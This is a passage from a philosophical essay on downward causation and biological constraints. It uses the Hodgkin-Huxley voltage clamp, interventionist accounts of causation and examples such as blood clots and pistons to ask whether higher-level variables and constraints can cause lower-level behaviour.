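Every causal step in this story is between one component and another. The link between Hal's tennis and his nerves and muscles is constitutive, because their activity is part of his playing tennis. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation and constitution a "mechanistically mediated effect". The forum post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* describes experiments similarly. An experimenter who seems to act on a whole and observe a change in a part has really acted on the whole's input, and the change has reached the part through other parts.

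This is a good account of Hal, and an even better one of Sperry's rolling wheel, but it may still leave something for downward causation to describe. The contractions that make up Hal's playing at one moment lead to glucose uptake a little later, and someone could just as well say that his playing caused the later uptake. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of their arguments is decisive, and that a determined opponent could adopt a notion of cause that avoids them. Their account would be more compelling if every case scientists call downward causation were like Hal's or the wheel's.

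### Saying hello loudly

Woodward thinks many of those cases are different, though he agrees with the critics about their own examples. In one of these, light strikes the eye and a protein called rhodopsin changes shape. This change is one stage in turning the light into a nerve signal, so the whole process can't cause it.

On Woodward's account, causes and effects are always variables, whereas membranes and channels are things. A channel is part of a membrane, but it doesn't follow that the channel's conductance (how easily current passes through it) is part of the membrane's voltage, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Similarly, when a smith plunges a red-hot sword into cold water, cooling the whole sword changes the cracks and grains inside the steel, but the cracks are not part of the cooling. When someone stirs a tank of fluid, energy passes from the large eddies to smaller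 and smaller ones. The transfer takes time, so the whole isn't acting on what it consists of at that moment.

Lewis's requirement still serves a purpose, because some variables are too closely connected for one to cause the other. Woodward tests for this with independent fixability, which two variables fail if some value of one rules out some value of the other.

Suppose one variable has the values "says hello loudly" and "doesn't say hello loudly", and another has the values "says hello" and "doesn't say hello". One of the four combinations is impossible, because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. The variables therefore fail the test, so neither can cause the other. We can reach this verdict without deciding whether saying hello is a "part" of saying it loudly.

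A combination counts as possible here unless it conflicts with logic, mathematics or the definitions of the variables. Combinations that conflict only with the laws of cause and effect still count as possible, because otherwise a cause that always produced its effect would fail the test just for being reliable. A particle's position and momentum pass, even though momentum is defined through the rate at which position changes, because a particle at any given place can have any momentum. Wanting a beer and drinking one also pass, because people often want a beer and don't drink it, or drink one only out of politeness. This counts against an argument some philosophers used to make, that a desire can't cause the action it is a desire for because the two are logically connected.

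The test shows only that two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other. Finding out whether one does cause the other takes experiments, and those on membrane voltage are unusually good.

### The loop in a nerve impulse

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the nerve impulse in the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre about half a millimetre thick. The inside of a resting axon is roughly 65 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During an impulse the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts and falls back, all within a few thousandths of a second.

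The model treats a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit. The membrane stores charge, as a capacitor does, while sodium ions, potassium ions and a small "leak" of other ions carry current across it. In modern notation the equation for the voltage V is:

C dV/dt = I − g<sub>Na</sub>m³h(V − E<sub>Na</sub>) − g<sub>K</sub>n⁴(V − E<sub>K</sub>) − g<sub>L</sub>(V − E<sub>L</sub>)

C is the membrane's capacitance, and I is any current that an experimenter supplies. Each E is the voltage at which the flow of that ion would stop. The constants g<sub>Na</sub>, g<sub>K</sub> and g<sub>L</sub> are the largest conductances the membrane can have for sodium, potassium and the leak, and Hodgkin and Huxley set them at 120, 36 and 0.3 millisiemens per square centimetre. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the maximum is available at a given moment. Each has an equation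 of the same form, which for n is:

dn/dt = α(V)(1 − n) − β(V)n

Here α and β are rates that depend on the voltage. When the voltage rises, α increases and β decreases, so n climbs and potassium flows more easily.

So the voltage affects the conductances, the conductances determine the currents, and the currents change the voltage. A small stimulus raises V, which quickly raises m. Sodium is more concentrated outside the axon than inside, so it flows in and raises V further, which raises m again. Meanwhile h falls and n rises, but more slowly. Within about a millisecond, these changes shut off the sodium current and let potassium out, and the voltage drops.

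In this model, the voltage alone does not determine its later values. Just after an impulse, an axon can pass through its resting voltage yet fail to respond to a stimulus that would normally make it fire, because h is still low and n is still high. Two axons with the same voltage can therefore behave differently afterwards. The question is whether a variable like this can be a cause. Denis Noble, a physiologist who works on the heart, describes the voltage's effect on the channels as downward causation.

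### Holding the voltage still

In an ordinary impulse, the voltage and the conductances change together so fast that nobody can tell which is affecting which. Hodgkin and Huxley separated them with the voltage clamp, then a recent invention. They threaded fine wires down the inside of the axon to measure the voltage and supply current. An amplifier compared the measured voltage with the value they had chosen and adjusted the current to remove the difference. The clamp works like the landlord's thermostat, but it corrects errors in a tiny fraction of a second.

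While the clamp is on, sodium can rush into the axon without changing the voltage, because the amplifier immediately cancels the charge it brings. The current the amplifier supplies therefore measures the current through the membrane.

When they stepped the voltage up and held it there, current flowed inwards for about a millisecond, then outwards until the step ended. The early inward current disappeared when they replaced the sodium in the surrounding seawater with choline, a larger ion that can't get through, so sodium must have been carrying it. They could then work out the sodium and potassium conductances separately by subtracting one record from the other. In one axon, a step of 10 millivolts brought the potassium conductance to about 1.5 millisiemens per square centimetre, and a step of 100 millivolts to about 20.

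The timing of these changes matters for the part-whole objection. After a step, the voltage reached its new value almost at once, but the potassium conductance took several milliseconds to catch up, so the axon briefly had a high voltage and a low potassium conductance. Later experimenters produced the same kind of mismatch with poisons such as tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels at any voltage. Physiologists have therefore set voltage and conductance separately in the laboratory, which shows that the two pass the test of independent fixability without any subtle judgement about what is metaphysically possible.

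This is not what happens with Hal. Nobody can hold him to a vigorous game of tennis while his muscles stay at rest.

Craver points out in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* that Hodgkin and Huxley insisted their model was not an explanation. They didn't know what in the membrane let the ions through, and they chose the powers of m, h and n to fit the curves. This limits what we can learn from the model about how a channel works, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that changing the voltage changes the conductances, because the clamp experiments establish that without any theory of channels.

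### Can causes go round in a circle?

Craver and Bechtel's point about asymmetry seems to apply to the loop between voltage and conductance. Each affects the other, whereas the sun affects a shadow but not the reverse.

Woodward answers that a loop can contain two ordinary causal relations, each with its own direction. A diagram of the loop has one arrow from voltage to conductance and another from conductance to voltage. Setting the voltage with a clamp breaks the arrow into the voltage, because the clamp rather than the channels now determines its value, but leaves the arrow out of the voltage intact. If the conductances still change when the clamp changes the voltage, that is evidence for the downward arrow, from voltage to conductance. Intervening on the conductances, with a drug for instance, breaks the downward arrow and tests the upward one in the same way.

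The same method works for rank and serotonin in monkeys. Moving a monkey to a new troop tests whether rank affects serotonin, and giving him a drug that raises his serotonin tests whether serotonin affects rank. Monkeys given the drug do rise in rank. When no one intervenes, a monkey's rank and serotonin presumably reflect both influences, but each influence is still real.

Each effect in the loop also takes time. The voltage now affects the conductance slightly later, and that conductance affects the voltage later still, so nothing causes itself. Woodward doesn't claim that adding times solves every puzzle about loops. In *Downward Causation Defended* he observes that causal cycles are common in biology, so a theory of causation that prohibited them would have a problem anyway.

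Hodgkin and Huxley also checked that the two arrows they had measured made up the loop. They had worked out how m, h and n depend on voltage with the clamp on, which broke the loop. They then put these relations into the full equations, let the voltage vary freely, and calculated what an unclamped axon would do. The calculated impulse had about the right shape and travelled at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 measured in the axon. If voltage and conductance had merely been changing together because of some third thing that the clamp disturbed, there would be little reason to expect so close a match.

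On Craver's "mutual manipulability" criterion, a component is constitutively relevant to how a mechanism works if changing the component changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does changes the component. Woodward notes that voltage and conductance appear to meet this criterion, so by Craver's standard their relation would be constitution. But any causal loop would meet it too, so the criterion doesn't distinguish constitution from causation that runs both ways. A feedback loop would also produce the same symmetry that made downward causation look suspicious.

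### A heartbeat with one arrow missing

Noble adapted Hodgkin and Huxley's equations to heart muscle in 1960. He later used a computer model of a pacemaker cell, the kind that sets the heart's rhythm, to show what downward causation contributes. He let the model beat normally for a few cycles and then removed the feedback from the cell's voltage to its channels, leaving everything else in place. The rhythm ended, and the activity of each type of channel settled to a constant level.

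The equation for n shows why. If the voltage that the channels respond to is fixed, α and β are constants, and n can only approach α/(α + β) and stay there. The same is true of m and h. None of these variables appears in the equation for another, so they can affect one another only through the voltage, and they cannot oscillate when it is fixed.

Noble takes this as evidence against the idea that a program in the genes, or in the proteins they specify, drives the heartbeat from below. If the channels produced the rhythm on their own, it should have continued. The simulation illustrates this point well, but it is weaker evidence than the clamp experiments. Noble built the effect of voltage on the channels into the model, so removing it could only show what the rest of the model does alone. Removing the channels' effect on the voltage would also have stopped the beat, because the rhythm comes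 from the channels and the voltage acting on each other.

Edward Lakatta and colleagues have found that calcium stores inside real pacemaker cells can keep releasing calcium rhythmically for a while even when a clamp holds the voltage fixed. Physiologists still disagree about how much of the natural rhythm depends on this release and how much depends on changes in voltage.

### Interventions with fat hands

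So far, the case for downward causation has relied on the clamp being an intervention on the voltage. Some philosophers deny that it is one, because nobody can change a voltage without also moving charges. An intervention is "fat-handed" when it changes its target and, by a separate route, something else that could affect the result, like a thick finger that presses two piano keys at once.

Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, starts from an apparent inconsistency. Woodward infers causation from interventions, and Craver infers constitution from interventions that look much the same, but there are many arguments that causation between the levels of a mechanism makes no sense. If Woodward and Craver are both right about the same experiments, those arguments seem to be wrong. Romero answers that the interventions connecting a mechanism with its components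 are fat-handed, so they are not evidence of causation between levels. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* agrees that only common causes can change both a mechanism and its lower levels, but adds that fat-handed interventions are not enough to establish constitution without further restrictions.

This diagnosis fits Hal. Whatever gets him playing also gets his muscles contracting, because the contractions are part of the playing. It does not fit voltage and conductance. The clamp changes the potassium conductance only by changing the voltage, and the conductance changes a few milliseconds after the voltage does.

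The clamp is, however, fat-handed with respect to Q, the exact arrangement of charges on the two sides of the membrane. The voltage V supervenes on Q, so the clamp cannot alter V without altering Q. Could Q alone cause the effects attributed to V? This is the exclusion worry again, expressed in terms of experiments. It is no longer a question about parts and wholes, because the charges that realise the voltage are mostly ions in the fluid on either side of the membrane, not channels.

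In *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, Baumgartner develops the worry using Woodward's own 2003 definitions. Baumgartner writes about minds and brains, but the argument is general and applies to voltage as follows. A proper intervention on V must not be correlated with any cause of the conductance that lies outside the path through V. Q is such a cause, since V supervenes on Q rather than being caused by it. But every change in V brings a change in Q, so a proper intervention on V is impossible, and by the 2003 definitions V causes nothing.

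Baumgartner shows that a general permission to leave variables such as Q out of the list would lead to absurd causal conclusions. Suppose that turning the knob on a stove closes the circuit of an indicator lamp and also heats a burner under a pan of water. If we may leave out the knob and the burner, closing the circuit counts as an intervention on the lamp. Since the water boils whenever the lamp has been on for a while, we would have to conclude that the lamp makes the water boil.

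Woodward made a narrower change in 2011. Experimenters must still control for ordinary causes such as the burner, but they need not control for a variable tied to V by supervenience or definition. Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that an intervention on a higher-level variable *should* change its realiser in some way that fits the new value. The realiser is therefore not a confounder (an outside influence that could mislead the experimenter).

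One of Woodward's supporting examples is total cholesterol, which is the sum of a low-density kind that promotes heart disease and a high-density kind that prevents it. The total can't change while both kinds are held fixed, so a test of its effect on the heart shouldn't require holding them fixed. Another example is a drug trial, in which researchers vary whether patients get the drug and aren't expected to hold its chemistry constant.

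(Cholesterol is an odd choice in one respect. The same total can consist mostly of the harmful kind or mostly of the protective kind, so changing the total has no regular effect, and by Woodward's own standard it is a poor candidate for a cause. It does illustrate the mistake in the test.)

Baumgartner replies that these examples are too easy. Total cholesterol is just the two kinds added together, and the researchers assume that the drug works by its chemistry. So there is only one causal process, described in more or less detail, and nothing to confound the results. But some nonreductive physicalists believe that mental properties have causal powers their physical bases lack. If they are right, an experiment that changes both a mental property and its physical basis can't establish which of them produced the effect.

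That is a serious objection to anyone who wants an experiment to prove that minds have powers of their own, but it is much weaker in the case of voltage. Physicists can calculate the voltage from the arrangement of charges, just as doctors can add up the two kinds of cholesterol. Nobody who works on axons believes that the voltage has powers beyond those of the charges. By Baumgartner's own reasoning, there is only one process here, and Q is not a rival that the experimenters should have held fixed.

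### Two diagrams that no experiment can tell apart

Baumgartner has another objection that Woodward's amendment doesn't remove. The clamped axon can be drawn with arrows to the conductance from both Q and V, or with an arrow only from Q, so that V has no effect on the conductance. These diagrams differ only in what would happen if V changed while Q stayed fixed. That change is impossible, so no experiment that anyone could perform would distinguish the two diagrams.

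Woodward's amended definitions always select the diagram with the downward arrow. Baumgartner thinks this can be read in two ways, neither of which is what defenders of mental causation wanted. It could be a claim that no higher-level variable is causally idle, which would be a bold claim to build into a definition. Or it could be a convention about drawing diagrams, in which case someone else could choose to draw as few arrows as possible.

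Baumgartner reports Woodward's answer that if no possible manipulation distinguishes the diagrams, they represent the same causal facts. This fits the rest of Woodward's theory. The clamp establishes that the conductance depends on the voltage, which is all that his kind of downward causation requires. But if his answer is right, the clamp can't be evidence for a push from the voltage in addition to the push from the charges.

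There may still be a reason to prefer one variable to the other. *Higher-Level, Downward and Specific Causation* accepts that, under the amended theory, no empirical evidence could support downward causation, even in principle, and appeals to proportionality instead. An exact arrangement of charges can be too specific to be the best choice of cause, like the exact dose in List and Menzies' drug example. Experiments can test whether other arrangements would have had the same effect, unlike the question of which diagram is right.

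Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) give the newest version of the objection in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*. They grant Woodward more but still reach Baumgartner's conclusion. They allow only sets of variables that pass independent fixability, so V and Q never appear in the same set, and they use a weaker definition of an intervention. Suppose that V causes the conductance, relative to some suitable set of variables. Replacing V with Q gives another suitable set, and by the same reasoning Q causes the conductance. But then anything that changes V also changes Q, which is a cause of the conductance that doesn't act through V. So it isn't a proper intervention on V, which contradicts the assumption that V causes the conductance. The argument requires only that V supervenes on Q and isn't identical to it. It doesn't assume the causal closure of physics or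 a ban on overdetermination.

Gebharter and Sekatskaya try to avoid the argument's conclusion by weakening supervenience. They suggest that a difference in someone's mental state may only make a physical difference very probable, instead of guaranteeing it. Even if this works for minds, it doesn't help with voltage, because two membranes with exactly the same charges in exactly the same surroundings have the same voltage. A defender of voltage as a cause has to reject an earlier step of the argument by insisting, with Woodward, that a variable's own realiser doesn't count as "another cause" that an experimenter must avoid disturbing. That seems right for a quantity that we can calculate from its realiser.

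### Does a channel respond to the whole membrane?

A channel is only a few nanometres across and opens or shuts according to the voltage across the membrane nearby. It cannot respond to what is happening at the far end of an axon several centimetres long. When an impulse is travelling, one stretch of the axon is near its peak voltage while another is still at rest. Woodward refers to the potential across "the entire membrane", which has a single value only because the wires inside a clamped axon keep the voltage the same along its length.

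The voltage near a channel is still a higher-level variable, like the temperature at the thermostat's sensor. At a resting voltage of around 70 millivolts, each square micrometre of membrane separates about 4,000 positive charges on the outside from as many negative ones inside. The ions constantly change places while the voltage stays the same. The distinction between the voltage near a channel and the voltage of the whole cell hardly matters in a pacemaker cell, which is so small that its voltage is nearly the same everywhere.

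Woodward claims only that local variations in the voltage don't matter to the shape of the impulse or the behaviour of the channels, not that there are none. There is a well-known exception. In 1957 Bernhard Frankenhaeuser and Hodgkin found that reducing the calcium around a squid axon to a fifth makes its channels behave as if the voltage had risen by 10 to 15 millivolts, although the voltage between the two fluids hasn't changed. The usual explanation is that calcium ions mask negative charges on the membrane's outer surface, so removing them alters the electric field inside the membrane, where the channel's voltage-sensitive part is. This local field moves the channel, and the voltage that physiologists measure is a reliable guide to it only while the fluids stay the same. In living animals they mostly do, so the voltage has a regular effect on the channels in normal conditions, which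 is all that Woodward's definition requires.

Voltage affects single channels as well as the conductance of the whole membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley's conductances are for a square centimetre of membrane, which contains a vast number of channels, so a critic could say that they show only one large-scale variable affecting another. Physiologists have since recorded from single channels. A channel opens and shuts at random even when a clamp holds the voltage steady, but the voltage changes the probability that it will be open. Woodward's definition counts a change in probability as an effect, so this is downward causation in a fairly strict sense, from a quantity that depends on thousands of ions to the behaviour of one protein.

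Craver and Bechtel could describe all of this without any causation between levels. Ions gather at the membrane, their combined field pulls on charged parts of the protein, and the protein changes shape. Ions and proteins are both components of the cell, and the voltage consists in how the ions are distributed. I see nothing false in that description, but it leaves out that no particular ions mattered. If they were all replaced with others in a different arrangement, while the voltage and the surrounding fluids stayed the same, the channel would be just as likely to open.

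## Is constraining a component a way of causing what it does?

Ion channels respond to changes in the voltage across a membrane, but many of the higher-level features that biologists mention hardly change while they have their effects. The layout of the arteries, for example, is the same at the end of a heartbeat as at the beginning. The arteries constrain the blood, as McKenzie's stationary piston constrains the gas, but it is not settled whether constraining something is a way of causing how that thing behaves.

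### Beads, hoops and parked cars

The idea of a constraint comes from mechanics. A loose bead can move in three dimensions and, when dropped, falls with acceleration g. If the bead is on a straight, frictionless wire that slopes at an angle α, its distance along the wire alone specifies its position. It accelerates along the wire at g sin α, which is half of g for a slope of 30 degrees.

The angle α does not appear in the law of gravity. Winning and Bechtel (2018), in *Rethinking Causality in Biological and Neural Mechanisms*, stress that the laws of force do not determine the constraints, so physicists have to discover the constraints by observation and add them to the equations. The wire exerts a force on the bead at right angles to the bead's motion, so it changes where the bead goes without giving it energy.

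A wire screwed to a bench is a fixed constraint on a bead threaded on it, and a wire that a motor swings round is a time-dependent one. The swinging wire pushes the bead partly in the direction the bead is moving, so it can give the bead energy.

They also differ in whether an equation between positions (and the time, if the constraint moves) can express them. Physicists call a constraint holonomic if one can. A bead on a circular hoop of radius R always satisfies x² + y² = R², however it got to where it is. A car's wheels are different, because they roll forwards and backwards but don't slide sideways. If the car points in direction θ, its velocity must satisfy:

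(dx/dt) sin θ − (dy/dt) cos θ = 0

This limits how the car can move at any moment. But with enough maneuvering, a driver can get it into any position, facing any way. The constraint is therefore non-holonomic, because no equation between positions can express it. The walls of a box of gas are also a non-holonomic constraint, for the simpler reason that they only require each molecule to be somewhere inside.

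A box with rigid walls is a fixed, non-holonomic constraint, so the two distinctions are independent. Winning and Bechtel, who take both distinctions from the physicist and theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, think that constraints in living things are commonly time-dependent and non-holonomic. Such constraints can change, and they leave the system some freedom to respond to disturbances.

### A microsecond and 120 days

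Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define constraint in a way that covers biology as well as mechanics. Suppose a process turns A into B. C is a constraint on the process, at a time scale τ, if the process goes differently under the influence of C than it would otherwise, and the features of C that make this difference are conserved while the process takes place. By this definition, a ramp constrains a ball rolling down it, but a log doesn't constrain the fire that burns it, because the fire consumes the log.

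Carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme in red blood cells, shows how much depends on τ. Most of the carbon dioxide from the muscles reacts with water in the blood and travels to the lungs in the resulting form. Without the enzyme, half of the dissolved gas would take several seconds to react, but blood spends only about one second in a capillary. One enzyme molecule can convert up to a million molecules of carbon dioxide per second, so each conversion takes about a microsecond. In that time the enzyme binds the carbon dioxide, changes slightly, releases the product and returns to its earlier state. A red cell makes no new proteins during its life of about 120 days, or ten trillion microseconds, so its enzymes have to last for months.

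The enzyme therefore constrains the reaction over a microsecond or a second, but not over a nanosecond, because it is changing then, or over a year, because the body has had to replace it by then.

Blood vessels are a more awkward case. Montévil and Mossio count the vascular system as a constraint on the flow of oxygen because its structure does not change in the time blood takes to go round the body, which is about a minute at rest. New vessels take days or weeks to grow, but the small arteries in a muscle widen within seconds when someone starts to run, so only the layout of the vessels is conserved over a minute. For a single stretch of artery, τ is the time blood takes to pass through it. Blood moving at 5 centimetres per second passes through a 1-centimetre stretch in a fifth of a second, and the width barely changes in that time. The width therefore constrains flow through short stretches,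 but only the layout constrains flow around the whole circuit.

### What the laws leave open

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi based his theory of levels on boundary conditions, the circumstances that the laws of nature operate in but do not determine. When Galileo rolled balls down slopes, for example, he chose the angles. In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (1968), Polanyi argues that a machine is under "dual control". The laws of physics and chemistry govern its materials, and its design determines their shapes. The design breaks none of these laws, which still apply to the pieces if the machine falls apart.

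Polanyi thinks the same is true of DNA. If chemical forces strongly favoured one sequence of bases, every DNA molecule would tend to have that sequence, and it could carry no more information than a crystal. DNA can work as a code because chemistry doesn't determine the order of the bases, much as the chemistry of ink doesn't determine what someone writes with it. Speech has several such levels. The voice can make many sounds, a vocabulary selects some of them as words, and grammar restricts how the words combine. Each level depends on those below it and leaves open possibilities that the next level restricts.

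Polanyi is right that the laws of physics and chemistry don't determine boundary conditions, but his conclusion that living things are irreducible to physics and chemistry doesn't follow. Those laws don't determine the shape of a river valley either, and valleys are reducible. Polanyi replies that with a valley, as with a test tube, we care about the process inside the boundary, whereas with a machine we care about the boundary itself. But he also says that a shift of attention can turn one type of boundary into the other, so his distinction depends on our interests, which seem a poor basis for a sharp division in nature.

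Pattee thought Polanyi had stated the problem very clearly, but rejected his conclusion. He wanted a theory of how constraints like those of a language could arise from the ordinary forces between molecules. In *Physical Problems of Decision-Making Constraints* (1973), he considers neurons too complicated a starting point and looks for the physical basis of symbols at a more fundamental level. Mossio and colleagues take from him the idea that a constraint requires an alternative description. At the level of particles, a wire is just more particles pushing on the bead. The description "a wire at 30 degrees" leaves out nearly everything about those particles but keeps the one fact that matters to the bead's path.

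So boundary conditions leave a gap only in a description that covers the bead and gravity but omits the wire, not in physics itself. Kim can start from the total physical state, which already includes the wire, and Polanyi's argument does not answer that version of the exclusion argument. It does support the more limited claim that the laws and states of the *parts being constrained* are not enough to determine what those parts do.

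### Changing the points

A train's route depends on how someone has set the points on the track, but that person supplies none of the energy that drives the train. According to Winning and Bechtel, control in general works this way. One mechanism alters a flexible constraint in another mechanism that is already running, and so changes how the second mechanism uses its energy. For example, a driver who presses the accelerator of a traditional car opens a valve, while the fuel supplies the energy that moves the car.

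In organisms, the controllers are inside the system. Hal's muscles, which took up more glucose when he played tennis, also contain the enzyme phosphofructokinase, which carries out an early step in breaking glucose down. That step uses ATP, but ATP also slows the enzyme by binding to it and changing its shape. The cell therefore uses less glucose when ATP is plentiful, and the enzyme speeds up when Hal serves and his ATP falls. The enzyme is a constraint over a single reaction, but the cell controls it over a longer period.

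Winning and Bechtel warn that levels of control are not levels of part and whole, since a controller can be a separate mechanism or even a part of what it controls. A single ATP molecule is much smaller than the enzyme it slows, but the concentration of ATP depends on billions of molecules, and raising it makes any given enzyme molecule more likely to be in its slower form. This is downward causation in Woodward's sense, and it resembles the effect of voltage on a channel. But this effect comes from changing the concentration, so it doesn't settle whether a constraint that stays the same can be a cause.

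### Why the clot goes to the lungs

The philosopher Lauren Ross (2023) argues in *Causal Constraints in the Life and Social Sciences* that constraining a component can be a way of causing what it does. When a blood clot forms in a large vein of the leg, it may break loose and block a vessel in the lungs. The clot explains why there is a blockage, and the layout of the vessels explains why it is in the lungs and not the liver, because the leg veins lead through the heart to the lungs, where the vessels narrow. Ross compares this to Fred Dretske's example of a switch wired to either a bell or a lamp. Flipping the switch determines when something happens, and the wiring determines whether it is a ring or a light. Dretske called the switch a triggering cause and the wiring a structuring cause.

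According to Ross, a causal constraint limits the possible outcomes, is external to the process it limits, is harder or slower to change than the other factors, and guides the outcome instead of triggering it. It must also meet Woodward's definition of a cause.

About a quarter of adults have a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart, left over from before birth. In these people, a clot from the leg occasionally passes through the opening, travels to the brain and causes a stroke. Ross therefore overstates her case when she says such a clot can't do damage anywhere but the lungs. But the exception supports her main claim, because a difference in anatomy changes where the damage occurs.

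Ross disagrees with Marc Lange, who holds that constraints explain things without causing them. In one of Lange's examples, a mother can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, and arithmetic explains her failure but doesn't cause it. But *Explanations by Constraint Not Just in Physics* (Lange, 2024) uses "constraint" for a principle that limits what kinds of causes there could have been, and that would still have held if the ordinary laws of nature had been different. A vein is not such a principle, since a surgeon can reroute it, so Lange's view of constraints is compatible with Ross's view of veins.

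### The brain's wiring diagram

In *The Philosopher's Error*, Amin uses Ross's account to defend causation from a whole to its own parts, an idea that Craver, Bechtel and Woodward all reject. Amin's example is the brain's structural connectome, the network of physical connections between its regions.

In 2022 Leon Weninger and colleagues classified patterns of activity in brain scans by how much information they carried, counting rarer levels of activation as more informative. They then calculated the minimum "control energy" needed to move a model of the brain from one pattern to another. This energy is a quantity in the model, not a measurement of the fuel a brain uses. When they shuffled the connections but preserved general features such as the distribution of connection strengths, the transitions required more control energy. The real wiring's advantage was greatest for transitions to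 the most informative patterns. Amin concludes that the connectome, which is at a higher level than the mechanisms that produce the activity, constrains those mechanisms.

The calculations are evidence that wiring affects activity, though nobody tested this by changing a brain's wiring. They don't show a whole acting on its own parts. On Ross's account, a constraint must be external to the process it limits. The wiring is external to the signals that pass through it, which it constrains, but not to the nerve fibres that make it up.

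Amin also argues that constraining causes resemble constitution, because they aren't distinct from their effects, act at the same time as them and run in both directions. This seems wrong about the connectome. The same wiring carries different activity from one second to the next, so wiring and activity are distinct enough to pass Woodward's test of independent fixability. Ross also says that a constraint shapes a process without the process shaping it in return. The connectome is a reasonable candidate for downward causation between variables, a kind of causation Woodward already accepts.

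### Isn't the piston just more molecules?

A gas molecule that bounces off a piston interacts with only a few of the piston's atoms, so all the causation may seem to be between particles.

Mossio and colleagues accept much of this. They discuss Bénard cells, the columns that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Billions of molecules circulate together in each cell. The philosopher Alicia Juarrero says that the global structure constrains each molecule it has captured. Mossio and colleagues answer that the cell *is* those molecules in that arrangement. Once a description includes how each molecule is related to its neighbours, a further constraint from the whole is redundant. On their view, a constraint acts on its surroundings and never on its own constituents. A Bénard cell acts as a constraint in this sense when it draws in surrounding water.

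The piston meets that condition, because its atoms are not part of the gas. In a gas so thin that its molecules rarely hit one another, a molecule crossing the cylinder at 500 metres per second hits the piston 2,500 times a second if the piston is 10 centimetres from the far end, and 5,000 times a second if it is 5 centimetres away. These figures would be the same for a brass piston as for a steel one, so it matters very little which atoms the piston is made of. The position of the piston is a higher-level variable, and it makes a regular difference to what one molecule does, even though every collision is between a molecule and a few atoms.

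The objection does show that a constraint need not be a case of downward causation. Montévil and Mossio's definition doesn't mention levels, and a blood vessel counts as a constraint whether it is described as a tube or as a collection of cells. Carbonic anhydrase also counts as a constraint, though it is one molecule acting on another. Treating a constraint as downward causation therefore requires a separate argument that the constraining feature is a higher-level variable.

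### Can something that isn't changing be a cause?

Ohmura and colleagues think that being a boundary condition or a constraint is not enough to make a higher level a cause, because a cause must come before its effect. They want to explain how an action starts, and a constraint that has been in place all along can't explain why the landlord reaches for the dial now and not a minute ago.

Most standing constraints come before their effects. The layout of the veins was there years before the clot, and the piston was in position before the molecule arrived. Constraint and effect are simultaneous only in idealised mechanics, where a perfectly rigid wire pushes back the instant the bead presses on it. A real wire bends slightly first. A standing constraint has not changed recently, but Woodward's definition requires only that changing it would change the effect.

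The objection is right that explaining *when* something happens requires a trigger. In Ohmura and colleagues' model, the trigger is a change in a sequence of symbols. The sequence specifies an equation the system must satisfy, for example that two neural networks give the same result whichever is applied first. Feedback adjusts the networks until the equation holds, and they then stay as they are until the sequence changes again. The sequence stays the same during the adjustment and determines the outcome, so it is itself a constraint by Montévil and Mossio's definition. The model adds an account of what changes the constraint, and is close to what Winning and Bechtel call control.

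### Limiting and producing

Someone who thinks that causes produce their effects may say that the heart moves the blood, while the arteries only stop it from going elsewhere. Montévil and Mossio accept that no energy or matter passes from a constraint to the process it constrains, and they apply this even to the heart. The energy comes from chemicals that the muscle cells use up. The heart's architecture is the constraint, which survives each beat and channels that energy into moving the blood.

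They also describe constraints as mostly limiting, since an enzyme only speeds up a reaction that was already possible. They distinguish time scales to reconcile this with Juarrero's view that constraints are generative. The reaction might happen by itself in a few centuries, but a cell that had to wait that long would not exist. Even so, "limiting" is an odd word for what carbonic anhydrase does, since it gives the reaction an easier route without ruling anything out.

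Constraints that rule things out can also make new things possible. In an example that Winning and Bechtel take from Cliff Hooker, a skeleton prevents many movements that an octopus can make, but it gives muscles something rigid to pull on. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* proposes a general notion of "enabling constraint" for similar reasons, based on a motion-sensitive cell in the retina. Compressed gas is a simpler case. It disperses if released into the open air, but it can lift a weight if it is behind a piston that can slide only upwards. The gas supplies the energy, and the cylinder and piston direct some of it into the weight.

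Winning and Bechtel hold that constraints are the basis of causal powers, because a system with no constraints would have only disorganised motion. This seems too strong, since two electrons alone in empty space repel each other in an orderly way even though nothing constrains them.

Supplying the energy for an effect differs from directing it, but it doesn't follow that only the supplier is a cause. If a surgeon ties off the artery to a patient's foot and the tissue dies, the knot has kept blood out without transferring anything to the tissue. Anyone who says that constraints aren't causes because they only limit has to say that the knot didn't cause the tissue to die.

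### A piston held by a pin

Montévil and Mossio's definition requires only that a constraint stay nearly the same for the time τ, not that it determine its own future. Suppose a pin holds a piston in place against compressed gas on one side. The piston confines the gas even though it stays still only because of the pin. While it is stationary, its position now is a good guide to its position a moment later. This can look like a brief form of closure, but if someone pulls the pin out, the piston moves.

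The constraints in a living body constantly depend on other things to maintain them. Cells repair the walls of the vessels, and many constraints maintain one another. The same is true of control. Winning and Bechtel describe controllers in organisms as a network in which others may control even a mechanism at the top of a local hierarchy, so there need not be any controller that runs by itself.

Dependence on lower-level detail would be more serious, as it was for the room's average temperature. If two sets of veins had the same layout but sent clots to different organs because their cells differed, the layout would not be what guided the clots. The pinned piston doesn't have this problem, even though its level is not closed.

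## Must a level be closed before its variables can act on lower ones?

A pinned piston confines a gas in the same way however the piston's own atoms are arranged. The harder cases are variables whose future depends on how they are realised. Woodward mentions one example, a tiger, in passing. Someone who meets a tiger will run away whatever the exact state of its molecules, because human eyes can't detect differences that small. But whether the tiger gives chase may well depend on small differences in its nerves and stomach, so knowing that a tiger is present isn't enough to predict what it will do.

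The voltage of a nerve cell is similar. It affects ion channels in a regular way, even though two axons at the same voltage can behave differently a moment later. Someone could conclude that neither variable is really a cause if they assume that a level's variables must determine their own future states, without lower-level details, before they can affect anything else.

### Irrelevant to which effect?

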